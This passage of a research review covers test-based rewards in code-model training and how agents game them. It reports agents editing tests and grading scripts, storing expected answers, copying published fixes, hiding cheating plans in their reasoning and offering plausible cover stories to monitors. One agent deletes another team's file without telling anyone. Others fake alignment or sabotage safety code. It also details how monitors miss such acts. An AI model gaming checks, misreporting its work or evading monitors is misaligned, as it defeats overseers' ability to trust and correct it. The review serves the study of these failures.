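With 16 candidates and δ − α = 0.2, about 285 tests bring this below 5%. This doesn't contradict the earlier formula, which assumes a fixed set of tests, whereas here the number of tests grows. But the bound holds only if the tests are independent and δ is larger than α for every wrong candidate. When a model misreads a problem, its tests may reject correct programs more often than they reject programs that share the misreading, and adding tests then makes a wrong choice more likely.

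Such cases also occur with models newer than Codex. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem in which the question marks in a string must be replaced so that the letters of a second string appear in it in order. Only 7% of GPT-4o's programs were correct, while 23% shared the same wrong behaviour. Tests written by the model failed to identify a correct program.

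Their remedy is to have the model solve related problems that need different algorithms. Here, one program lists every valid answer, and another works backwards from an answer to find the second strings that could have produced it. If the two agree, the software uses the listing program to check the original programs. A model is less likely to make matching mistakes in programs that work differently. The method found the correct program in this case. Across three models, it raised the probability that a selected program was correct by 16% over methods such as generated tests. It works only when someone can find a suitable related problem, and it sometimes selects no program.

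Sampling from several models is a simpler way to get variety, but different models often fail on the same tasks. Iyengar reports that 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were not solved by any of the 175 systems submitted to its leaderboard. Mixing the answers of two small models on mathematics problems added 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points it would have added if their failures were independent.

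## Using test results as a training reward

Picking the best of 100 programs doesn't change the model, so it will make the same kinds of mistake on the next task. Reinforcement learning updates the model, and test results can serve as the reward. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because software can check each answer without a human judge.

### Rewarding a program relative to its group

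A common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares several attempts at the same task. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide one round into four steps:

1. Sample a group of programs for one task.
2. Run the tests and give each program a reward, such as 1 if it passes them all and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each program's reward, then divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the program's advantage.
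4. Adjust the model so that programs with a positive advantage become more likely and programs with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size.

Suppose a model writes eight programs for the second-largest problem, and the test suite has no lists with repeated values and none with fewer than two numbers. Seven programs crash. The eighth is `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which passes. The average reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √(1/8 × 7/8), or about 0.33. The advantages are

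passing program: (1 − 0.125) / 0.33 ≈ +2.65

each failing program: (0 − 0.125) / 0.33 ≈ −0.38

Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards the mistake. If one of the seven used a correct method but contained a typing error, training also pushes the model away from that method.

The rarer a pass is within its group, the larger its advantage. If four of the eight had passed, each would have had an advantage of only +1. The larger advantage for rare passes helps a model learn from an occasional success on a hard task, but a lone false pass gets the same boost. If a correct program passes alongside the false one, both get +1.73, so training does not favor the correct one. If all eight get the same result, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

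Groups whose only passes are false are fairly common. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three small models on MBPP with its original tests, using groups of eight solutions. In 11.9% to 13.9% of the groups with at least one pass, a much larger test suite rejected every passing solution. The larger suite wrongly rejected some of these solutions, so the true share is lower.

### Partial credit

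On hard tasks, all eight programs often fail, which wastes the computing time spent on them. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed seems like a remedy, because programs that fail different numbers of tests then get different rewards.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards in otherwise identical training runs. The runs used GRPO or RLOO, a similar method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of 403 held-out problems solved.

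| Model and method | One attempt: all-or-nothing | One attempt: fraction passed | 16 attempts: all-or-nothing | 16 attempts: fraction passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

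Partial credit sped up early training in the first row's setup, but by the end it gave no reliable gain with one attempt and slightly worse results with 16. The reward varied more, as intended, but Li and colleagues argue that the problem is what it measures. A slow brute-force program can pass most of the tests, while a nearly correct one may fail them all because of a small mistake. When no program in a group passes every test, the updates from the partly successful ones also tend to push the model in different directions and largely cancel out.

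GRPO can make this worse by dividing by the standard deviation. If `sorted(xs)[-2]` passes eight of ten tests and the other seven programs pass none, it gets a reward of 0.8 but an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had passed all ten.

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe another fault in rewarding the fraction of tests passed. Most tests are easy, so the fraction mainly measures success on easy cases. For 53% of the problems in TACO, more than 90% of the tests were each already passed by at least 80% of the model's programs. Their method, VeRPO, gives less weight to easy tests and to tests with many others of similar difficulty, and it adds a separate reward for passing every test. It raised the share of problems solved in one attempt by up to 8.83 percentage points over other rewards. Li and colleagues had also tried weighting tests by difficulty, which made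 no real difference, so VeRPO's gain probably comes from its other two features. Partial credit can evidently help, but not when the reward is simply the fraction of tests passed.

### Feedback from some tests, reward from others

A model in training can also get test results as feedback while it works. *RLEF* (2024) was an influential early demonstration from Meta. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on CodeContests, allowing up to three attempts per problem. If a program failed a public test, the model saw the result and tried again. The reward, given at the end, was +1 if the last program passed all the public and hidden tests and −1 otherwise, with a penalty of 0.2 for any reply that contained no valid code.

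Because of the hidden tests, a model could not earn +1 just by copying expected outputs from the feedback into its next program.

Training taught the models to use feedback. The table shows the percentage of CodeContests test problems the models solved with three replies per problem, either written independently or revised after feedback.

| Model | Independent replies | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
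| 8B, before training | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| 8B, after training | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| 70B, before training | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| 70B, after training | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Before training, giving the models feedback barely improved their scores over fresh attempts. After training, it improved the smaller model's score by 6 points and the larger model's by 10. To check that the models were using the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with results from a different problem, and the trained models then repaired far fewer programs.

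Hidden tests prevent copying, but they can still be weak. The tests in CodeContests accept many slow programs, so RLEF would have rewarded some of them. After training, the models' first attempts exceeded the time limit more often, which fits this explanation, although there may be others.

### How wrong verdicts affect learning

As before, let *p* be the chance that a program is correct, *a* the share of wrong programs that pass, and *b* the share of correct ones that fail. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the expected reward equals the observed pass rate:

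*r* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that increases *r* fastest, which is the gradient, written ∇*r*. If the error rates are fixed, only *p* can change, and

∇*r* = (1 − *a* − *b*)∇*p*

Training then still moves the model towards correct programs, but more slowly. With *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.05, the useful gradient shrinks to 75% of its original size. If *a* and *b* add up to 1, the model learns nothing, and if they add up to more, it gets worse. Rad and colleagues find the same factor, 1 − *a* − *b*, in GRPO, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. They conclude that, as long as this factor is positive, such errors change how fast the model learns but not the eventual outcome.

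But *a* is not fixed if the model can learn to write wrong programs that pass. The gradient then has two more terms:

∇*r* = (1 − *a* − *b*)∇*p* + (1 − *p*)∇*a* − *p*∇*b*

The term (1 − *p*)∇*a* rewards the model for finding false passes. The weight (1 − *p*) is 0.1 on a task the model solves 90% of the time and 0.95 on a task it solves 5% of the time. The last term rewards the model for avoiding false fails, for example by using the format the tests expect.

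A simple calculation shows how much the difficulty of a task matters. Suppose *b* is zero and separate parameters control *p* and *a* through the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The push on the parameter for *p* is (1 − *a*)*p*(1 − *p*), and the push on the parameter for *a* is (1 − *p*)*a*(1 − *a*), so the ratio of the two is *p* to *a*. If 10% of wrong programs pass, the push towards correct programs is five times as strong as the push towards false passes on a task that the model solves half the time, but only half as strong on a task it solves 5% of the time.

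In a real model, the same parameters affect the probabilities of both correct programs and false passes. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse this case in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* and find that two effects determine whether false passes become a larger share of all passes. The first always favours false passes, and it strengthens as they become more common. The second depends on whether the parameter changes that make correct programs more likely relative to rejected ones increase the probability of false passes even more. This effect can favour either false passes or correct programs, so the share of false passes won't necessarily grow.

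### Errors that training tolerates and errors it exploits

Published experiments on faulty rewards seem to contradict each other, with some finding that training hardly suffers and others that it collapses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the rate of errors matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce them. When it can, *a* is not fixed, because the model can raise it.

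Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the fixed case. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and, with a set probability, reversed every test result for a whole group of programs. The model's average score on held-out problems was within 1 percentage point of normal training when they reversed up to 20% of groups, and about 2 points lower at 30%. With so few runs, the real loss could be larger, up to 2.9 points at 20%. Reversing a group's results flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so doing this with probability *e* multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 2*e*, which equals 1 − *a* − *b* when both error rates are *e*.

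Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a task came up, so the model could not learn to cause them, as it could with a real test suite that accepts the same wrong program every time. Training results were also worse when a language model predicted the test outcomes than when the tests were run. With a small model as judge, the rewards it gave kept rising while the real score fell.

Even random errors can lower a model's final score if training is short. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Rad and colleagues in which the factor was 0.3. The final score was 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 without errors. Several researchers have proposed correcting the gradient for known error rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, these corrections work on errors with fixed rates, but one failed on errors that followed the model's mistakes.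 They also report that nobody has tested the corrections on false passes that a model can learn to trigger.

Such errors can do severe damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using checkers with deliberate faults. One checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model began writing Python-like code with made-up output, and its success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. Another checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly". The model mostly added the word to proper calculations, and its success rate levelled off at 64.3%.

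Safety depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and whether the trigger tended to accompany right answers, so a low error rate at the start did not guarantee it. False fails were much less harmful. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally, as one would expect from the term −*p*∇*b*.

These faults were artificial, and the tasks did not involve programming. Zhang's experiment used the faults of a real test suite. One set of runs rewarded programs for passing MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other rewarded them for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training tasks.

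The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the model trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher on held-out problems, and the difference was very unlikely to exceed 0.75 points. False passes made up about 15% of rewarded programs throughout training. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 false passes from the main model and found that only 47.57% were definitely wrong. Most of the others were due to faults in the stronger tests or differences in convention.

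The wrong programs were mostly ordinary mistakes that the untrained model also made. The 55 programs with the most common recurring error were all different, so the model had not settled on one trick. In terms of the gradient, *a* was well above zero on some tasks, but the model did not learn to raise it.

This is reassuring only for small models and short training, since Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps. HardTests, which used a larger model and harder problems, did find some benefit from better tests. Zhang also found a way to predict, with little compute, which tasks would produce more false passes. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and noted which tasks had tests that accepted wrong programs. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those tasks were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

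Some models learn to cheat more readily than others. Gupta and Joshi describe Countdown-Code, a test environment in which the model can overwrite the code that checks its answer. Only two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. Six models were first trained on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained such cheating. Two of these six began cheating within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed.

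### The Qwen team's filter for faulty tasks

Gupta and Joshi report that nobody had yet studied these effects in training coding agents, but they seem to have missed *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, June 2026). The paper describes how the team trains Alibaba's models on repository tasks and what went wrong.

The team builds its tasks from merged pull requests and validates the tests much as SWE-bench does. It also built a quality judge, an agent that explores the repository, runs commands and reads the tests. The judge decides whether the instructions are clear enough to solve the task and whether the tests match them.

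The team checked the judge against human labels. The version that was best at judging whether the tests matched the instructions had 76% precision and 87% recall on that task, even with examples and the developers' fix to consult. The same version had 100% precision and 83% recall on clarity. Judging the match is harder because the judge has to work out what the tests cover as well as what the instructions mean.

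Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved. A trainer who keeps unsolved tasks because they look challenging will therefore keep many that are impossible. A version of Qwen-Turbo trained on the filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro than one trained without the filter, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

### Shortcuts during training

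An agent can still earn the reward on a good task by copying the answer. Before training, the team removed later commits from the repositories and turned off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. They then reviewed agent trajectories (records of what the agent did) for suspicious behaviour. Qwen-Turbo passed 59.99% of its attempts on the training tasks.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts (%) | Pass rate (%) | Difference from overall |
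|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11 | 56.55 | −3.44 |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.69 | 47.29 | −12.70 |
| Tampering with the grading software | 8.25 | 41.47 | −18.52 |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00 | 51.62 | −8.37 |
| Tailoring the patch to the grader | 8.78 | 56.39 | −3.60 |
| Retrieving the solution | 4.32 | 72.34 | +12.35 |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03 | 61.69 | +1.70 |

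The Qwen team's precautions may have reduced the benefit of those shortcuts, as the team infers from the first five rows, but the table isn't enough to establish this. An agent may tamper with tests mainly when it is stuck, so a low pass rate could reflect harder tasks. Finding out which behaviours training would reinforce requires comparing attempts at the same task. The correlations are also weak, at most 0.113 in size. The clearest warning is in the sixth row, where agents that retrieved the solution passed more often than average even though the team had tried to remove the obvious leaks.

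The team responded by monitoring the whole trajectory during training. The monitor checks commands, network access, Git operations, opened and edited files, and the final patch against a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original pull request. If an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, the agent gets a penalty. After each stretch of training, another agent reviews a sample of trajectories, especially ones that passed or set off the monitor, and adds any new shortcuts to the list.

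The next table compares Qwen-Turbo trained without and with the monitor, in percent of attempts. A pass is "hacked" if it set off the monitor and "clean" otherwise. The last column adds the two.

| Benchmark | Clean passes | Hacked passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49 → 64.98 | 41.35 → 0.70 | 77.84 → 65.68 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73 → 66.33 | 23.76 → 0.84 | 74.49 → 67.17 |
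| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.43 → 50.27 | 20.61 → 0.13 | 54.04 → 50.40 |
| Average | 40.22 → 60.53 | 28.57 → 0.56 | 68.79 → 61.09 |

With the monitor, hacked passes fell on average from 28.57% to 0.56%, and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Without it, the ordinary pass rate stayed high late in training while clean passes dropped sharply. Anyone looking only at test verdicts would have preferred the model trained without the monitor, since its pass rate was 7.7 percentage points higher.

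The monitored model has more clean passes, but it may not be a better programmer. The unmonitored model may have been able to solve many of the tasks on which it took a shortcut, but passes obtained that way counted as failures. If it could have solved 71% of those tasks without a shortcut, that alone would account for the whole gain of 20.31 points. A model that does the work is still more useful than one that looks up the answer, because a new bug has no published fix.

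### What the monitor's own figures leave open

The same monitor supplied the training penalty and determined which passes counted as clean. A model could lower its count of hacked passes by giving up shortcuts or by switching to ones the monitor doesn't detect, and both would look the same in the table. Training encourages the switch, because an undetected shortcut earns the full reward.

Much of the improvement seems real. The team kept updating the list of patterns, and the total pass rate fell. If the model had replaced every shortcut with an equally effective hidden one, the total should have stayed about the same. But the fall cannot show how many of the remaining passes did not use shortcuts.

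"Clean" also describes how the agent got its patch, not whether the patch is correct. A copied fix is usually correct, and an agent that works honestly can still pass a weak test with a wrong patch. The study therefore does not measure how many clean passes are false passes.

Moya and colleagues prove that a trainer cannot tell from the tests' verdicts alone whether all the passing programs are correct. Even a complete record of every program and every change to the model could be the same if some were wrong. A reviewer who reads trajectories adds outside knowledge, for example that copying a published fix is not allowed, but can catch only the shortcuts they recognise. Moya and colleagues propose checking the true correctness of some passing answers and using the results to adjust the training. In their experiments, including one with a language model, this reduced wrong answers that passed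 and increased correct ones.

Someone who had no part in building the monitor could check a random sample of the Qwen model's clean passes. Another useful test would be to rerun the tasks with internet access blocked, much as Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub for a different model.

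## Detecting and measuring models that game their tests

Before anyone can count or penalise test gaming, as the Qwen team's monitor does, they have to distinguish it from ordinary mistakes. A wrong program can pass the visible tests for three reasons:

- It has a bug that no visible test triggers. `sorted(xs)[-2]` is an example, and a model could easily write that line without seeing any tests.
- The model tried to do the task but fitted its code too closely to the tests it could see, as Claude Opus 4.7 did with the graphics program it tuned for *d* = 2.
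- The model gamed the tests, as with the program that only stores the two example answers.

All three count as overfitting in the broad sense, so telling them apart requires looking at how the program passed the tests.

For this reason, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, do not treat passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones as evidence of gaming on its own. In two of their examples, a program passes the visible tests and fails on other inputs, but only the first is gaming. The first task asks for the largest number below *n* that divides *n* evenly. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and a model wrote a program that always returns 1. The model wrote in a code comment that this was to make the test pass. In the second task, a program had to sort a list, make it start at 1 and limit how much it rises at each step. A model's program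 did everything except set the first number to 1. Every list in the visible tests already contained a 1, so the bug didn't show.

Hidden tests can also miss gaming, such as copying the developers' fix.

### Forms of gaming and rules for counting them

A model can game its tests by hard-coding the answers to tested inputs, editing the tests, or changing the problem into one it can solve. It can also interfere with the software that compares or reports results, or take the answer from somewhere it should not look.

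Khalifa and colleagues counted stored answers by giving GPT-5-nano each program with its visible and hidden tests and asking whether the program copied test values or returned a constant chosen to pass. Its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They divided the number of gamed programs by the number that passed the visible tests, because dividing by all programs would give a model that failed every task a gaming rate of zero.

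A rule based on running the code can detect gaming without a judge. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) counts a program as gamed only if a scan finds one of three known tricks in the code, the ordinary test software passes it, and a stricter grader that blocks those tricks fails it. The scan alone could flag code that never ran, and the stricter grader alone could fail a program for unrelated reasons. But the stricter grader uses the same test inputs, so a program with stored answers passes both graders and isn't counted as gamed. The two Qwen models in the study earned most of their passes under the stricter grader with stored answers.

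### Countdown-Code's training experiments

Countdown-Code is a number game in which the model has to combine given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the code that checks the answer, and it returns both. The training reward depends on the returned checker, but the researchers separately check whether the answer is correct. In this game, a wrong answer that passes proves gaming, because it can pass only if the model has altered a file.

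Gupta and Joshi's review reported that a few worked examples of cheating, included in the training data by accident, led some models to cheat during later reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed, as trainers commonly do. Fewer than 200 of these had passed because o4-mini altered the checker or the problem without being asked to. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on this set and then with reinforcement learning, cheated on 96% of problems. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, it almost never cheated and solved about 78% of the problems properly, the best result of any remedy they tried.

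A penalty for altering the files also worked. It kept cheating below 20% while real performance continued to improve, and it requires only comparing the files before and after. Instructions not to touch the checker reduced cheating faster, but the stricter wording drove the real success rate to zero.

The gaming carried over to other coding tasks. On HumanEval, with up to three tests visible, the share of passing programs that the judge labelled as gamed rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. On harder LeetCode problems, the share reached at most 14%. The models had learned to override a checker, but on HumanEval they mostly stored answers, so they seem to have learned more than one way to game tests. The instruction in the HumanEval prompt that only passing the check counted may have encouraged gaming, but the untrained models rarely gamed the tests with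 the same prompt.

### ImpossibleBench

*ImpossibleBench* makes the tests contradict the task, so nobody has to judge each program. Its "one-off" version changes a test's expected output. If the task is to return the second-largest number in a list, for example, the expected output for [5, 9] might change from 5 to 6. A correct program then fails, so any program that passes must violate the specification. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds the false one, so no ordinary function can pass both.

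The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests of 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems and of tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For the SWE-bench tasks, they ran the altered tests on the developers' fix and on the unchanged code, both of which should fail. This check removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, leaving 349 tasks. They did not check the LiveCodeBench problems this way because those problems had no standard solutions.

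The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. The main instructions told them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% (three of 103) of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. One likely reason for the gap is that the SWE-bench agents had a full set of tools, which usually increased cheating. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

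Small changes to the set-up had large effects on the conflicting versions:

| Change | Benchmark | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest prompt → strictest | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% → 1% |
| Loosest prompt → strictest | LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% → 33% |
| Looser prompt → strict | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% → 54% |
| Looser prompt → strict | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% → 50% |
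| Adding an option to stop and flag the task | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% → 9% |
| Adding an option to stop and flag the task | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% → 12% |

GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time even with a prompt that didn't ask them to pass the tests. It seems harsh to call every pass cheating under the loosest prompt, because it told models to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible here. The option to flag a task reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1 than for the two OpenAI models. Repeated feedback had a smaller effect.

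Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped models from editing the tests, though not from storing answers. The result with hidden tests also supports the benchmark's main assumption that honest solutions fail the altered tests. If many of those tests had still accepted honest solutions, models that couldn't see them would have passed more often.

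*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, that an agent faced with an obviously contradictory test may decide the task is broken and openly repair it. This is a fair criticism when the prompt leaves the agent to guess what the user wants, but it is weaker against the strictest prompt, which tells the agent to stop.

### Current models

Those figures are all for models from 2025. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, August 2026) ran ImpossibleBench on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. The paper does not give the prompt or the benchmark version, so these figures don't show that models have become more likely to cheat. On EvilGenie, which also measures gaming in code, the same four models cheated at most 2% of the time.

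Developers also publish such figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model gamed 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when the prompt discouraged gaming. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

Roth and colleagues' own benchmark uses ordinary tasks that an agent can solve honestly. They put the solution and the hidden tests in a folder the agent can reach, and software records whether it opens them. The table shows the percentage of 89 command-line tasks on which the agent opened them, for each of three prompts.

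| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended shortcuts | Told not to open solutions or tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 7.0 |

The middle column is the most realistic, because a user can ask an agent not to cheat but can't list every shortcut in advance. Gemini's increase in that column could be chance, since each model tried each task once. The first column probably overstates dishonesty, because a notice in the folder explains what the files are but does not forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them, but the software still counted that run. However, the software can't detect cheating that doesn't involve the folder.

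The newest comparison, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 private scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of 20 models, at 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

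Gray Swan's measure covers more than test gaming. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

CheatBench covers ten kinds of work, including software engineering. Three of the models it tests also appear in Gray Swan's results. All figures are percentages.

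| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench, all ten categories | CheatBench, software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 | 78 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 | 75 | 5 |

One paper reports cheating rates of both 5% and 75% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and what counts as cheating differs between its task categories. In the software tasks, it means looking for the existing fix, for example in the project's history. In other categories, it can mean reading a colleague's work or using a chess program. An agent may take one kind of opportunity and ignore another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) found the same in text-based games, where GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited a planted bug in 28% of trials.

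The wording of a task also affects how often models cheat. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in a chess task so that it asked agents to show their ability against other players instead of asking them to beat the best chess algorithms. Cheating fell sharply, perhaps because the original wording made using a chess program seem acceptable. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work often reduced cheating in their tests, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work.

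Agents opened Roth and colleagues' planted files more often on harder tasks, but in ImpossibleBench they cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy. A planted answer saves more work on a hard task, while getting around a contradictory test in a large project may require understanding the project.

Benchmarks also calculate cheating rates differently. In CheatBench's software category, a task counts as positive if any attempt cheats, so more attempts can only raise the rate. Gray Swan averages over runs. A rate is therefore useful for comparing models under one set-up, or the same model before and after a change. It is not a general measure of a model's honesty, and as Phan and colleagues point out, a low score shows only that the agent did not take the particular opportunities to cheat that it was given.

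### Detecting gaming in agent trajectories

Outside these specially built tests, finding gaming requires reading what the agent did. When there are thousands of trajectories, this is usually done by another model, called a monitor. ImpossibleBench is a good test for monitors because every pass is a known violation. Monitors based on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet detected 42% to 50% and Opus 57% to 65%.

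Some agents gave plausible reasons for what they had done. In one task, a program had to stop preferring an outdated setting, but the altered test required the old behaviour. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that satisfied the test and described it as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted this explanation.

Showing a monitor several trajectories at once can help it detect reward hacking. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, built a set of 517 trajectories, 249 of them honest. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories and three software engineers checked them. GPT-5.2 scored 45% when given one trajectory at a time and 63% when given ten together.

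The score that the paper calls a detection rate is a macro F1 score, which averages how well the monitor identifies gamed trajectories and how well it identifies honest ones, counting both misses and false alarms. It is therefore different from the share of gamed trajectories that the monitor caught. With this mix of trajectories, a coin toss would score about 50%. A monitor with no false alarms would score 45% by catching about one gamed trajectory in eight, and 63% by catching just over a third. Comparison clearly helps, but even a monitor that scores 63% may miss most of the gaming.

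The monitors were fairly good at detecting edited tests and code aimed at particular tests. They were much worse at detecting leaked information or misuse of tools, which depended on what the agent was allowed to do. They also tended to classify a trajectory as acceptable if the user in it had accepted the result or the agent had disclosed a shortcut.

GRPO training already produces a group of attempts at each task, which monitors could compare to detect cheating. But the monitors did better when 90% of the group was honest than when 25% was, so comparison is likely to help less if a model has learned to cheat on most attempts.

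Public institutes also use monitors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has one that reads an agent's reasoning and actions, and it treats the monitor's results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. At NIST, the US standards institute, people confirmed every reported case of successful cheating, which removes false alarms but does not find missed cases.

### Reading a model's reasoning

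Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this may include a plan to game a test. A trainer could penalise such reasoning, but Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that this can lead a model to hide its plans, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). As Khalifa and colleagues summarise the study, the model at first gamed its coding tasks openly, for example by rewriting the grading scripts. Under more pressure from training, it hid its intentions and kept gaming at a high rate.

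A model can avoid this penalty, like the one in the Qwen team's training, by hiding its gaming instead of stopping. A trainer who uses the reasoning as a training signal may therefore no longer be able to use it to detect gaming. It seems safer to read the reasoning without rewarding or punishing it, though the trainer then needs another way to stop the gaming.

A model's reasoning can be incomplete even without such a penalty. Hu and colleagues trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on programming problems, using a reward that did not favour concealment. When the models gamed the tests, their reasoning left out the trick or presented it as legitimate about 30% of the time for the two Qwen models and nearly 100% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When asked about the tricks, one of the Qwen models could recognise them as gaming, but it described its own use of them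 as a way to prevent gaming.

A model can reason that it should not cheat and then cheat anyway. In a CheatBench task on designing proteins, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs because doing so would misrepresent its abilities, but its next command opened the file containing them. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have classified this as a refusal.

### From gaming tests to other misconduct

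In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to game tests can lead a model to misbehave in unrelated settings. They gave a model information about ways to game tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to game the tests, and it also began to pretend to share its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and try to sabotage code for safety research.

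Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Three measures reduced the wider misconduct: preventing the gaming, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that gaming was acceptable. With the last measure, called inoculation prompting, the model still learns to game the tests. The usual explanation for why the misconduct does not spread is that the model has permission to game the tests, so it is not also learning to act against its instructions.

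Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation prompting on Countdown-Code. The models cheated on nearly every problem while they had permission to cheat, and almost never after the researchers removed that permission. However, the real success rate fell early in training and only partly recovered. The researchers measured only cheating on the game, not wider misconduct.

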